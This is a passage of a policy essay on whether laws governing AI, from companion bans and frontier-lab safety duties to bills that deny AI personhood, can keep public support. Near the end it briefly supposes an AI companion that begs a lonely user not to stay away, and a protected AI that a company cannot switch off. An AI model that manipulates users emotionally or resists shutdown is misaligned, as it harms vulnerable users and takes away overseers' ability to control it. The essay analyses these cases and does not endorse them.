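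There is no comparable collection of what users in Italy wrote. The rise in VPN searches suggests that some of them badly wanted ChatGPT back, and they would have wanted it back however they had lost it.

### From a product decision to a law

A company's withdrawal of a product can help legislators estimate how much users would lose under a similar law. In the inequality, *B* is large for someone attached to an AI companion, whether OpenAI or a government takes the companion away. Withdrawals can also reveal practical problems, such as users being unable to export their conversations, before a legislature repeats them.

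The protests are much less useful for predicting compliance. OpenAI did not order anyone to stop using AI companions, so a user who switched to a rival wasn't disobeying anyone. Few people feel a duty to accept a company's product decisions as they might accept a law, so *D* is barely relevant. The protests can't show whether a user who thought a legislature had the right to ban her companion would give it up more willingly, or whether she would look for an illegal substitute if there were no legal ones left.

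People may also judge a regulator's motives differently from a company's. OpenAI had commercial reasons to prefer its new model, so users could suspect that its concern for their wellbeing was an excuse. A regulator doesn't profit from the replacement, so its concern should be more believable, but the Chinese users who blamed the government's birth policy suspected a different motive.

Protest also affects companies and regulators differently. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it alone controlled the decision and did not want to lose customers. Italy's authority had a legal complaint about OpenAI's use of data that protest could not resolve, and it let ChatGPT return only when OpenAI changed its practices. Legislators who expect protests on the scale of #keep4o should therefore decide beforehand what evidence would make them change a rule, since users will have learned from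 August 2025 that a large enough protest can work.

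## Do rules that bind only AI companies need public support?

The public can't disobey a law that requires a company to test its models before release, report accidents, guard a model against theft or wait before training the next one. Some rules on companies take a product away from users, as Italy's order to OpenAI did, but most safety duties leave the product on sale. If these duties fail, it will probably be because companies resist them, politicians weaken them or customers move to a supplier they don't cover.

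### A few companies with a lot to lose

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could put an inspector in each one, which it could never do with millions of chatbot users. But their small number also makes the companies much better organised politically than the people a rule protects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule costs six companies $100 million each and is worth $10 a year to each of 250 million adults. Its first-year benefits are $2.5 billion, about four times its $600 million cost. Yet each company has a reason to spend tens of millions to defeat the rule, while hardly any voter would give up an afternoon to save it.

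The political scientist James Q. Wilson described this pattern in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He thought such laws usually pass only when someone rouses the public, often after a scandal. SB 1047 had majority support, but few voters cared much about it. So for a rule on companies, public support matters more for countering lobbying than for securing compliance.

### Persuasion first

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of how to make companies comply. They recommend that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only when a company doesn't cooperate. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid, with most cases ending at the wide base, where regulators give advice and warnings. Fines are the next level up, followed by prosecution, and the loss of the company's licence is at the narrow top.

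They favor starting gently because companies have mixed motives. Some managers want to do the right thing, and a regulator who treats them as crooks gives them a reason to stop trying. Others comply only when threatened, so the regulator must back persuasion with possible penalties.

Penalties in the middle of the pyramid matter because regulators rarely use a drastic penalty for an ordinary breach. Suppose one regulator can only shut a company down, which would cost the company $500 million, and there is a 0.1% chance that she would do so over a skipped test. The expected penalty is $0.5 million. A second regulator can impose a $5 million fine, and there is a 50% chance that she would, so the expected penalty is $2.5 million. A company that saves $1 million by skipping the test would expect to gain from skipping it under the first regulator and lose under the second.

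In a study of Australian nursing homes, *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Toni Makkai (1991) found that managers' beliefs about the likelihood and severity of penalties barely predicted whether their homes met the standards. In a later study, they found that compliance improved after visits from inspectors who criticised failings but treated managers with respect, and got worse after visits from inspectors who treated managers as bad people. They did not assign inspectors to homes at random, and nursing homes are very different from AI companies, but the pattern is what Tyler would expect.

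Rules that seem pointless also cause resistance. In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan describe companies that responded to unreasonable enforcement by doing the bare minimum, withholding information and fighting in court.

Withheld information would be especially damaging in AI. Inspectors can test a finished chatbot themselves, but they can't easily see what a model did during training or whether a researcher raised a concern about it. A resentful company could answer every question the law requires it to answer and volunteer nothing else.

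Public opinion can also reach companies through *S*. Neil Gunningham, Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp mills for *Shades of Green* (2003) and found that pressure from neighbours and campaigners helped explain why some mills went beyond what the law required. AI companies have few such neighbours, but their employees and customers could apply similar pressure.

Starting with persuasion is a poor idea when a single breach could be catastrophic. Braithwaite treats starting with persuasion as a presumption that a regulator can override. Overriding it seems justified when a company releases a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not when a company files a report late.

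### Anthropic's limits on its own models

So far, the main limits on access to frontier models in the US have been companies' own decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding them.

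On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On 30 November, the company said it had paused general releases of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The pause will last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on improving future ones.

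None of this took away a model that people already used, and nobody had spent a year confiding in Mythos Preview. That probably explains why there was nothing like the protest over GPT-4o. Fable 5's safeguards come closest to taking something away, since a security researcher with an innocent question may get a worse answer than she paid for, but she can still use the model.

If the law required these limits, the most important change would be that rivals had to follow them too. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company that slows down alone therefore loses ground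 to its rivals and achieves little. Levi describes a similar problem with taxpayers who are willing to pay but don't want to be suckers if others don't.

A legal duty would also make the limits harder to drop when money is short. But a company facing fines for every dangerous answer would probably send more harmless requests to the weaker model, just as ByteDance removed study tools along with companions. Somebody would also have to decide who gets early access to a model like Mythos Preview. A small security firm that Anthropic leaves off its list of partners loses a business opportunity, but if a government chose the partners, the firm could reasonably ask for published criteria and an appeal.

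### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law with five elements. Stanton (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.

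The other two elements concern speed. One would limit how AI can be used to improve AI, perhaps by making companies wait before a much more capable model helps to build its successor. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days. The other would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants it to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This requirement is close to Tyler's idea of neutrality, and it would matter a great deal to a company that had just spent heavily on a model it couldn't use.

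The plan is much less restrictive than a ban. Amodei thinks a halt to AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can add to, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

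### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. He argues that large labs can afford the fixed cost of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

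The arithmetic behind this objection is correct. A compliance bill of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and twice the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. But the start-up would pay only if the law covered it. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, so they would not cover a firm that adapts a small model to process insurance claims. Sacks's objection therefore depends on which companies the law covers and whether later legislators change that.

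A high threshold also has a drawback, because it exempts smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting them is fairer to start-ups but makes it easier for activity to shift to models the law doesn't cover.

The five proposals would also affect Anthropic's interests in different ways. If Anthropic is in the lead, a 60- to 90-day wait would hurt it, because rivals could catch up while it can't use its best model to extend that lead. A limit on the whole industry's pace might help it in that case, by preserving the companies' current ranking. Critics who suspect self-interest would do better to judge each proposal separately than to condemn the whole plan.

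### Does it matter who is asking?

Trustworthy motives are one of Tyler's four elements of fairness, but almost everybody in this debate has an interest in the outcome. Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In September, Sacks had portrayed alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But Sacks is himself a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments (Revolving Door Project, 2026, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a hostile profile by an advocacy group).

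A 1966 experiment helps explain why the charge of capture is so effective. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should have less power. He was quite persuasive in arguing that they should have more, because people trusted him when he seemed to be speaking against his own interest.

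A company that asks for regulation seems at first to be arguing against its own interest, like a criminal who wants stronger courts. Once somebody explains that the rules would burden its competitors more, it seems as self-interested as a criminal who wants weaker ones. Sacks can therefore weaken Amodei's case for regulation by changing what people think Amodei stands to gain, without showing that the rules are bad.

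A company can answer suspicion by accepting a loss, and Anthropic's delays did set it back, but they also bring benefits. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices, so a well-publicised delay may make up for part of the loss. In June, more than five months before the flotation, Amodei was already calling for governments to have the power to block dangerous systems (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*). This timing makes it less likely that he took the position to impress investors, though a company prepares for a flotation long in advance.

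Support from people with less to gain is more convincing. In July, 1,134 staff of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Mowshowitz's support is also somewhat convincing, because he thinks Anthropic is moving too fast.

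Nobody seems to have measured how far suspicion of Amodei or Sacks changes the public's view of the rules themselves. But Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials now see AI leaders as a political liability. A sensible rule may therefore do better if someone other than an AI leader proposes it.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a more lasting remedy for capture, which was to let public interest groups see everything the regulator sees and take companies to court themselves. These groups could then watch for officials who have grown too friendly with a company. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do part of this job, provided the company doesn't choose and pay them.

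### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred promises from AI companies to binding rules. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent part of the board, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

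The accord had no dates until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has now committed that by 31 December it will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

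In Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, regulators start with persuasion and move up to penalties if it fails. A voluntary scheme without penalties has only the first step, and similar schemes have a discouraging record. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no penalties for members who ignored it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. One explanation is that poor performers joined to improve their reputations.

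In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that American industrial plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. An auditor's report on an AI company could have a similar effect if the government read it and could act on it.

The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", which might have served as a threat, but the companies had little reason to expect a law if they broke their word. In the week it was signed, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)), and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. A Republican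 objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026)).

### Open-weight substitutes

Displacement threatens limits on frontier models more than disobedience does. Someone who can't get a restricted American model can download an open-weight one. The best of these are Chinese, and in December 2026 they were still some months behind the best American models. That fits Epoch AI's earlier estimates of the average lag, which were about three months for open-weight models in 2025 and seven months for Chinese models since 2023.

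A limit on access therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability. If the lag is six months, an ability that an American company withholds in April may be available to anyone by October. The delay helps if defenders use it, as Anthropic's partners were supposed to do by repairing their software. It helps much less against a danger that has no fix, such as detailed help with a biological weapon.

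Developers of open-weight models can also limit their models' abilities. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so even a developer that was trying to be careful released a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

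Rules that slow development could shorten American labs' lead over Chinese developers. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and produce two new generations of models a year. If a 75-day wait delayed each generation by the full 75 days, they would lose about five months a year, and the lead would be gone in about 14 months. This is the worst case, because researchers could carry on with older models during the wait, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic limits with export controls on chips, better security and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

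A user who does not resent a safety rule may still choose an open-weight model that the rule does not cover because it is cheaper. Public support does not prevent this displacement, which depends on price, quality and what other governments do.

### Who weakened the laws?

Several AI rules had been cut back or delayed by the end of 2025, but none of these changes followed a public outcry against the rule.

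| Rule | What happened | Main pressure for the change |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's 2023 order that developers report safety tests | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | A new president's campaign promise |
| Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring | In August 2025, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 | Technology companies, other businesses and the governor |
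| The EU's duties for high-risk AI | In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delays of up to 16 months | Industry and some governments; technical standards were also late |
| New York's RAISE Act on frontier models | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating weaker terms | Technology companies and investors |

The RAISE Act is the clearest example of industry influence. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final terms lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly.

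Lobbying doesn't fully explain the delays. Colorado's governor had doubts about his state's law when he signed it, and European companies could fairly complain about having to meet unfinished standards. A delay can be a sensible correction as well as a concession to lobbyists, and it is hard for outsiders to tell the two apart.

Public support didn't prevent any of these changes, but it may have helped stop a larger one. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The proposal was simple enough for voters to understand, and politicians in both parties could see the risk of defending it, whereas few people would have noticed a smaller fine in the RAISE Act.

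Opponents of regulation have since tried less conspicuous routes. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The SANDBOX Act, a Senate bill, would let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules that hinder AI products. Such exemptions can leave a rule on the books but without effect. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* criticizes the bill as a way to bring about much broader deregulation.

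Defeats can be temporary for supporters of regulation too. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need votes from a good number of Republicans, whose own voters mostly think AI is moving too fast.

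## Could laws that deny AI systems any interests lose public acceptance?

Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to prevent the law from treating an AI system as a person. Some also declare that AI systems have no feelings. Unlike safety duties for companies or bans on AI companions, these bills mostly limit what courts can recognise, not what people or companies can do. The four states that have passed one are Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

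A legal person is anything that can have legal rights or duties. Corporations are legal persons, for example, because they can own property and people can sue them. AI systems have no such rights or duties under current American law, so laws that deny them legal personhood change very little today. Those laws could still lose public acceptance if many people came to believe that the AI systems they talk to can suffer.

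### What the bills contain

Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican who chairs the Ohio House's technology committee, introduced House Bill 469 (HB 469) in September 2025. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software or machine that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning, and produce outputs by computation. It declares all such systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state".

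The next clauses deny AI systems any legal status. An AI system can't be a person, a spouse or a domestic partner. It can't be a company's director, officer or manager, or own anything, including a bank account or a copyright. Whatever it produces belongs to the person responsible for it. If someone marries an AI system or appoints one to a board, the marriage or appointment is void.

Most of the remaining clauses concern harm. An AI system can't be liable, so responsibility falls on the owner or user who employed it. Developers and manufacturers may also be liable if a defect in the system caused the harm. Owners must supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. Owners or developers must report incidents that cause death, serious injury or major damage.

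Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to manage her flats, and it wrongly cuts off a tenant's heating in January. Under HB 469, the tenant could seek damages from the landlord, who couldn't defend herself by blaming the AI. If bad design caused the mistake, the tenant could also sue the developer.

Missouri's HB 1746 had almost the same contents. Utah's HB 249 is much shorter. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from recognising personhood in 11 categories, including AI, animals, plants, bodies of water and the weather. It rules out both human personhood and the kind that corporations have.

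| | Ohio HB 469 | Missouri HB 1746 | Utah HB 249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares AI nonsentient | Yes | Yes | No |
| Denies AI legal personhood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separately rules out marriage, property and company office | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decides who pays for harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Status in late 2026 | Still in a House committee | Died when the 2026 session ended | In force since May 2024 |

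Ohio's legislators have until December to pass the bill, but Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that they probably wouldn't pass any AI rules in time. Missouri's bill had won committee votes of 10–0 and 9–0. Ungovr, a site that tracks state laws, attributes the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills to pressure from the Trump administration and fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband funds. Neither explanation suggests that the public objected.

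### Sentience, status and damages

Ohio's bill combines a claim of fact (AI systems have no feelings), a denial of legal status and a rule about who pays for harm. These are separate matters. Corporations are legal persons even though they have no feelings. An elephant has feelings but is not a legal person, and if it tramples a visitor, the zoo may have to pay. Holding the zoo liable doesn't require anyone to deny that the elephant feels pain.

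Claggett's main reason concerns damages. He told Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, that he wants courts to establish that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". This gives him some reason to deny AI legal status too, because if a company could set up its AI agent as a separate legal person with $100 in the bank, someone who suffered $1 million of damage might recover only $100.

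The marriage clause has a similar purpose. Claggett told Fox News that he wants to stop AI systems from acquiring a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical or financial decisions.

He bases the claim about sentience on his religious belief that humans are made in the image of God and that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". Someone who doesn't share that belief can still accept the liability rule, which would work just as well without it.

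Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Jonathan Simon, a philosopher, make a similar point in their reply to the bill, *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025). They agree that people shouldn't be able to marry ChatGPT and that today's AI is probably not conscious. But they note that the law stops people from marrying animals without declaring that animals have no feelings. They think legislators should leave the question of whether AI has feelings to the evidence, just as American law on brain death relies on medical indicators that experts review.

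They also argue that the definition of AI is far too broad. It could cover a brain implant that restores memory or a prosthetic limb that interprets nerve signals, and they ask whether a veteran with such a limb could still marry. That seems exaggerated, because the bill denies status to the AI system, not the person using it. But the definition does cover a lot of ordinary software. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University and broadly supports the bill, told Evans that it would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation. Claggett promised to tighten the wording, but a year later the official version had not changed.

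Companies have mostly fought over damages. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, called Ohio's liability rules "an existential risk" for developers. In Missouri, the committee softened the corresponding rules. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* would have exempted a negligent company from punitive damages if it had followed the bill's risk management standards. The committee kept the declaration that AI is nonsentient, and nobody spoke against the bill at the hearing.

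### What the public believes

Early surveys found that many Americans were open to the idea that AI has a mind. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and about two-thirds gave it at least some chance of having experiences. That share would include anyone who thought the chance was tiny. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate its capacity for experience higher.

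In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, about one in five Americans thought some AI system was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. At most about a fifth could therefore have held both views. More people, 69%, wanted to ban the development of sentient AI.

Those surveys are out of date because people were answering about much weaker models. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about when AI systems might have experiences of their own. The median estimate of the chance that this would happen by 2034 was 30% among the public and 25% among researchers. More people supported than opposed welfare protections for such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals.

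Evidence from 2026 is more limited. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) describes a poll which found that three-quarters of Americans think AI can't make ethical decisions. That is only loosely related to sentience, since a dog can be sentient without being able to make ethical decisions. Fox News cites a marketing firm's survey in which 16% of chatbot users had wondered whether the AI was sentient, which doesn't mean they believed it was.

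No pollster seems to have asked voters about the bills to ban AI personhood. Legislators' votes offer a rough guide, because politicians rarely back something almost unanimously if their voters strongly oppose it. Oklahoma's House passed a ban 94 to 2, though it did not become law. Tennessee's passed 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to FastDemocracy. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, is introducing a similar bill there, so the idea isn't confined to Republicans.

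Utah's vote was closer, 58–11 and 19–6, but the argument there was mostly about nature. Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* explains that activists wanted the law to recognise the shrinking Great Salt Lake's right to exist. The bill's list of excluded things happened to include AI.

Denying AI legal status therefore probably fits American opinion at present, but declaring that AI can never be conscious fits it less well. In the 2025 survey, the median member of the public gave only a 25% chance that AI systems with experiences would never exist, so Claggett is much more certain of this than a typical American. If the public turns against these measures, it will probably reject the claim about sentience first.

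### Would anyone need to disobey?

A ban on AI companions works only if people stop using them, but a state can deny personhood to AI without anybody changing their behaviour. Someone who thinks the second law is wrong has few ways to break it, so *B* in the inequality from the beginning is close to zero for almost everyone.

Judges are the main exception. American judges make some of the law through their decisions, so without a ban a judge could in principle recognise an AI system as a legal person. According to AI Frontiers, the laws' main effect is to prevent this. A judge who objects to such a law can still rule that it violates the state's constitution.

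The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), a group that seeks legal rights for animals, sued Utah in January 2025, arguing that legislators had taken over the courts' job of deciding who has rights. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the group had no standing to sue and was asking the court to make policy. The case was still pending in June 2026.

Lower officials have even less room to defy the law. A county clerk could give a woman and her chatbot a marriage licence, but it would have no legal effect under Ohio's bill, HB 469. The woman could also hold a wedding without a licence, as a Japanese woman did with her AI partner in November 2025, and the bill sets no penalty for that. The bill might hurt her feelings, and people as attached as the Chinese users who lost their companions might care about that a good deal, but it would not take away any legal right she has now.

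Companies could also keep treating their models as if they might have interests. Anthropic calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain". In 2025 it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have any welfare to protect. Ohio's bill provides that no AI system shall "be considered" conscious, but it sets no penalty for anyone, including Anthropic's researchers, who considers one conscious. A state that tried to punish that opinion would violate the right to free speech.

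In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, worries about a less direct effect, that officials will treat the question of AI consciousness as closed. He draws a comparison with a 1996 law in which Congress told a federal health agency not to spend certain funds on campaigning for gun control. Researchers could still legally study gun violence, but the money available for such studies fell by 96% afterwards. The comparison is weak, as Rost partly concedes, because none of the AI bills deals with research funding.

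The parts of HB 469 that companies could break have little to do with consciousness. A company could fail to report an accident or to supervise a risky system. It could also appoint a human director who approves whatever an AI system decides. The appointment would be valid, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the director wasn't using his own judgment. These are ordinary problems of deterrence, and they would be the same if the bill didn't mention sentience.

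### The elephant cases

The Nonhuman Rights Project's lawsuits show that the law can deny something personhood for a long time even when most people believe it has feelings. The group has asked courts to free captive animals through habeas corpus, which lets prisoners challenge unlawful detention.

In 2022, New York's highest court ruled against Happy, an elephant who lived alone at the Bronx Zoo, though two judges dissented. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elephants in January 2025. Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons* reports the court's observation that all of the Nonhuman Rights Project's petitions had been denied for the same or very similar reasons. Hawaii's Supreme Court scheduled a hearing on two more elephants, Mari and Vaigai, for 9 November 2026, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project (2026).

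Experts in the Colorado case described elephants' self-awareness and empathy (ABA Journal's *Animal Law*). The elephants still lost, because having a mind didn't make them legal persons. So even if many more people come to think AI is conscious, that might not produce much pressure for AI personhood. People who worry about animals can also support laws against cruelty, which protect animals without making them persons.

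Even so, elephants are a poor guide to AI in several ways. Scientists can compare an elephant's brain and behaviour with a human's. Chatbots, unlike elephants, learn from millions of human descriptions of distress, so a chatbot's statement that it is unhappy is very weak evidence that it is. It is also unclear what freeing an AI system would involve, whereas Happy's lawyers could name a sanctuary for her.

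The number of AI systems matters too, because a company can copy one a million times, whereas a court that freed Happy would have freed one elephant. AI Frontiers points out that giving each copy a vote could let the company decide an election.

In 2014, a New York court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person, partly because chimpanzees can't carry out legal duties. An AI agent may be able to keep a contract or pay compensation, so a court would find it harder to use this argument against an AI system.

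### How a refusal to recognise something can fail

Laws that refuse to recognize AI systems cost little to maintain. The Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated that HB 1746 would cost the state nothing, and no inspectors are needed to catch violators. Such laws also produce no visible violations to convince people that the law has stopped working, as bootlegging did during Prohibition.

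But courts and legislatures can still undo such laws when opinion changes. In 1996, Congress barred the federal government from recognising same-sex marriages, by 342 votes to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. That year, Gallup found that 27% of Americans thought such marriages should be legally valid. The Supreme Court struck down the main part of the law in 2013, and Congress repealed the rest in 2022, when support had reached 71%. The lopsided votes in Tennessee and Oklahoma are therefore weak evidence of what voters will think in 2050.

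Same-sex couples could describe what the law had denied them, such as an inheritance or a place at a partner's hospital bed, and relatives could confirm it. Nobody doubted that both partners were people. An AI system's supporters would first have to persuade others that the system could be harmed at all. A woman who loves her chatbot can testify to her own loss, but that supports a claim about her interests, not the chatbot's.

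Public acceptance of these laws may start to erode for practical reasons rather than out of sympathy for AI systems. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could give them a reason to obey the law. An AI agent that needs money for computing power has something to lose if a court can fine it, whether or not it feels anything. The same rights could also help a dangerous system build up wealth and influence, and nobody yet knows which effect would be larger.

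If businesses came to want such arrangements, legislators could make narrow exceptions without recognizing AI systems as persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project points out that Utah already treats pets somewhat like legal persons so that money left for a pet's care goes to the pet. A state could similarly let an AI agent hold a deposit to cover any damage it causes.

Rost complains that these laws close the question permanently, and suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. "Permanently" is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary law by a simple majority. But someone has to campaign for repeal, and AI systems can't vote. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of the bills, reports that they have so far met almost no organised opposition. An expiry date would force legislators to look at the evidence even if nobody had lobbied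 them.

### When the law protects what people see as a tool

The opposite mismatch would arise if a government protected AI systems while most people regarded them as appliances. Suppose a law banned verbal abuse of chatbots. A man who thinks his chatbot is a kind of calculator would see nothing wrong with swearing at it, so *M* would be about zero. His conversations are private, so *p* would be tiny. If his friends thought the law ridiculous, *S* would be negative. Only *D*, his sense of duty to the legislature, would give him a reason to comply, and that could weaken too if he found the law absurd.

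He would also be less likely to come round to the law than Irish smokers were to the smoking ban, because he would notice no benefit unless he already believed the chatbot could suffer.

Duties on companies would be easier to enforce. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the models it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. A law could require the same of its few rivals, and most users would never notice. The public would be much more likely to get angry if a law protecting AI systems stopped a company from switching off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which considers what rights an AI person might have, takes it as clear that humans would have a right to protection from AI.

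Governments have shown little interest in making AI systems legal persons. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that AI might need a form of "electronic personality". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that officials have since backed away from this idea and, in more recent documents, warned against treating AI as human. It also cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for expanding legal personhood.

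Some researchers consider AI personhood dangerous as well as unpopular. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to frontier systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because the systems operate like swarms. Even if these arguments rule out personhood, a conscious swarm might still deserve some protection from suffering.

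### Matching appearance to reality

People's beliefs about AI feelings depend partly on how companies design and describe their products. In one experiment reviewed in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), people gave robots more moral consideration when researchers described the robots as able to feel.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo (2025) propose an "emotional alignment design policy", under which designers should make AI systems that evoke emotional reactions appropriate to the systems' actual capacities and moral status. People may feel too much concern for an AI companion that has no feelings but begs a lonely user not to leave, and too little for a system that can suffer but looks like a spreadsheet program. A design can also evoke the wrong kind of emotion, such as amusement at a system in distress.

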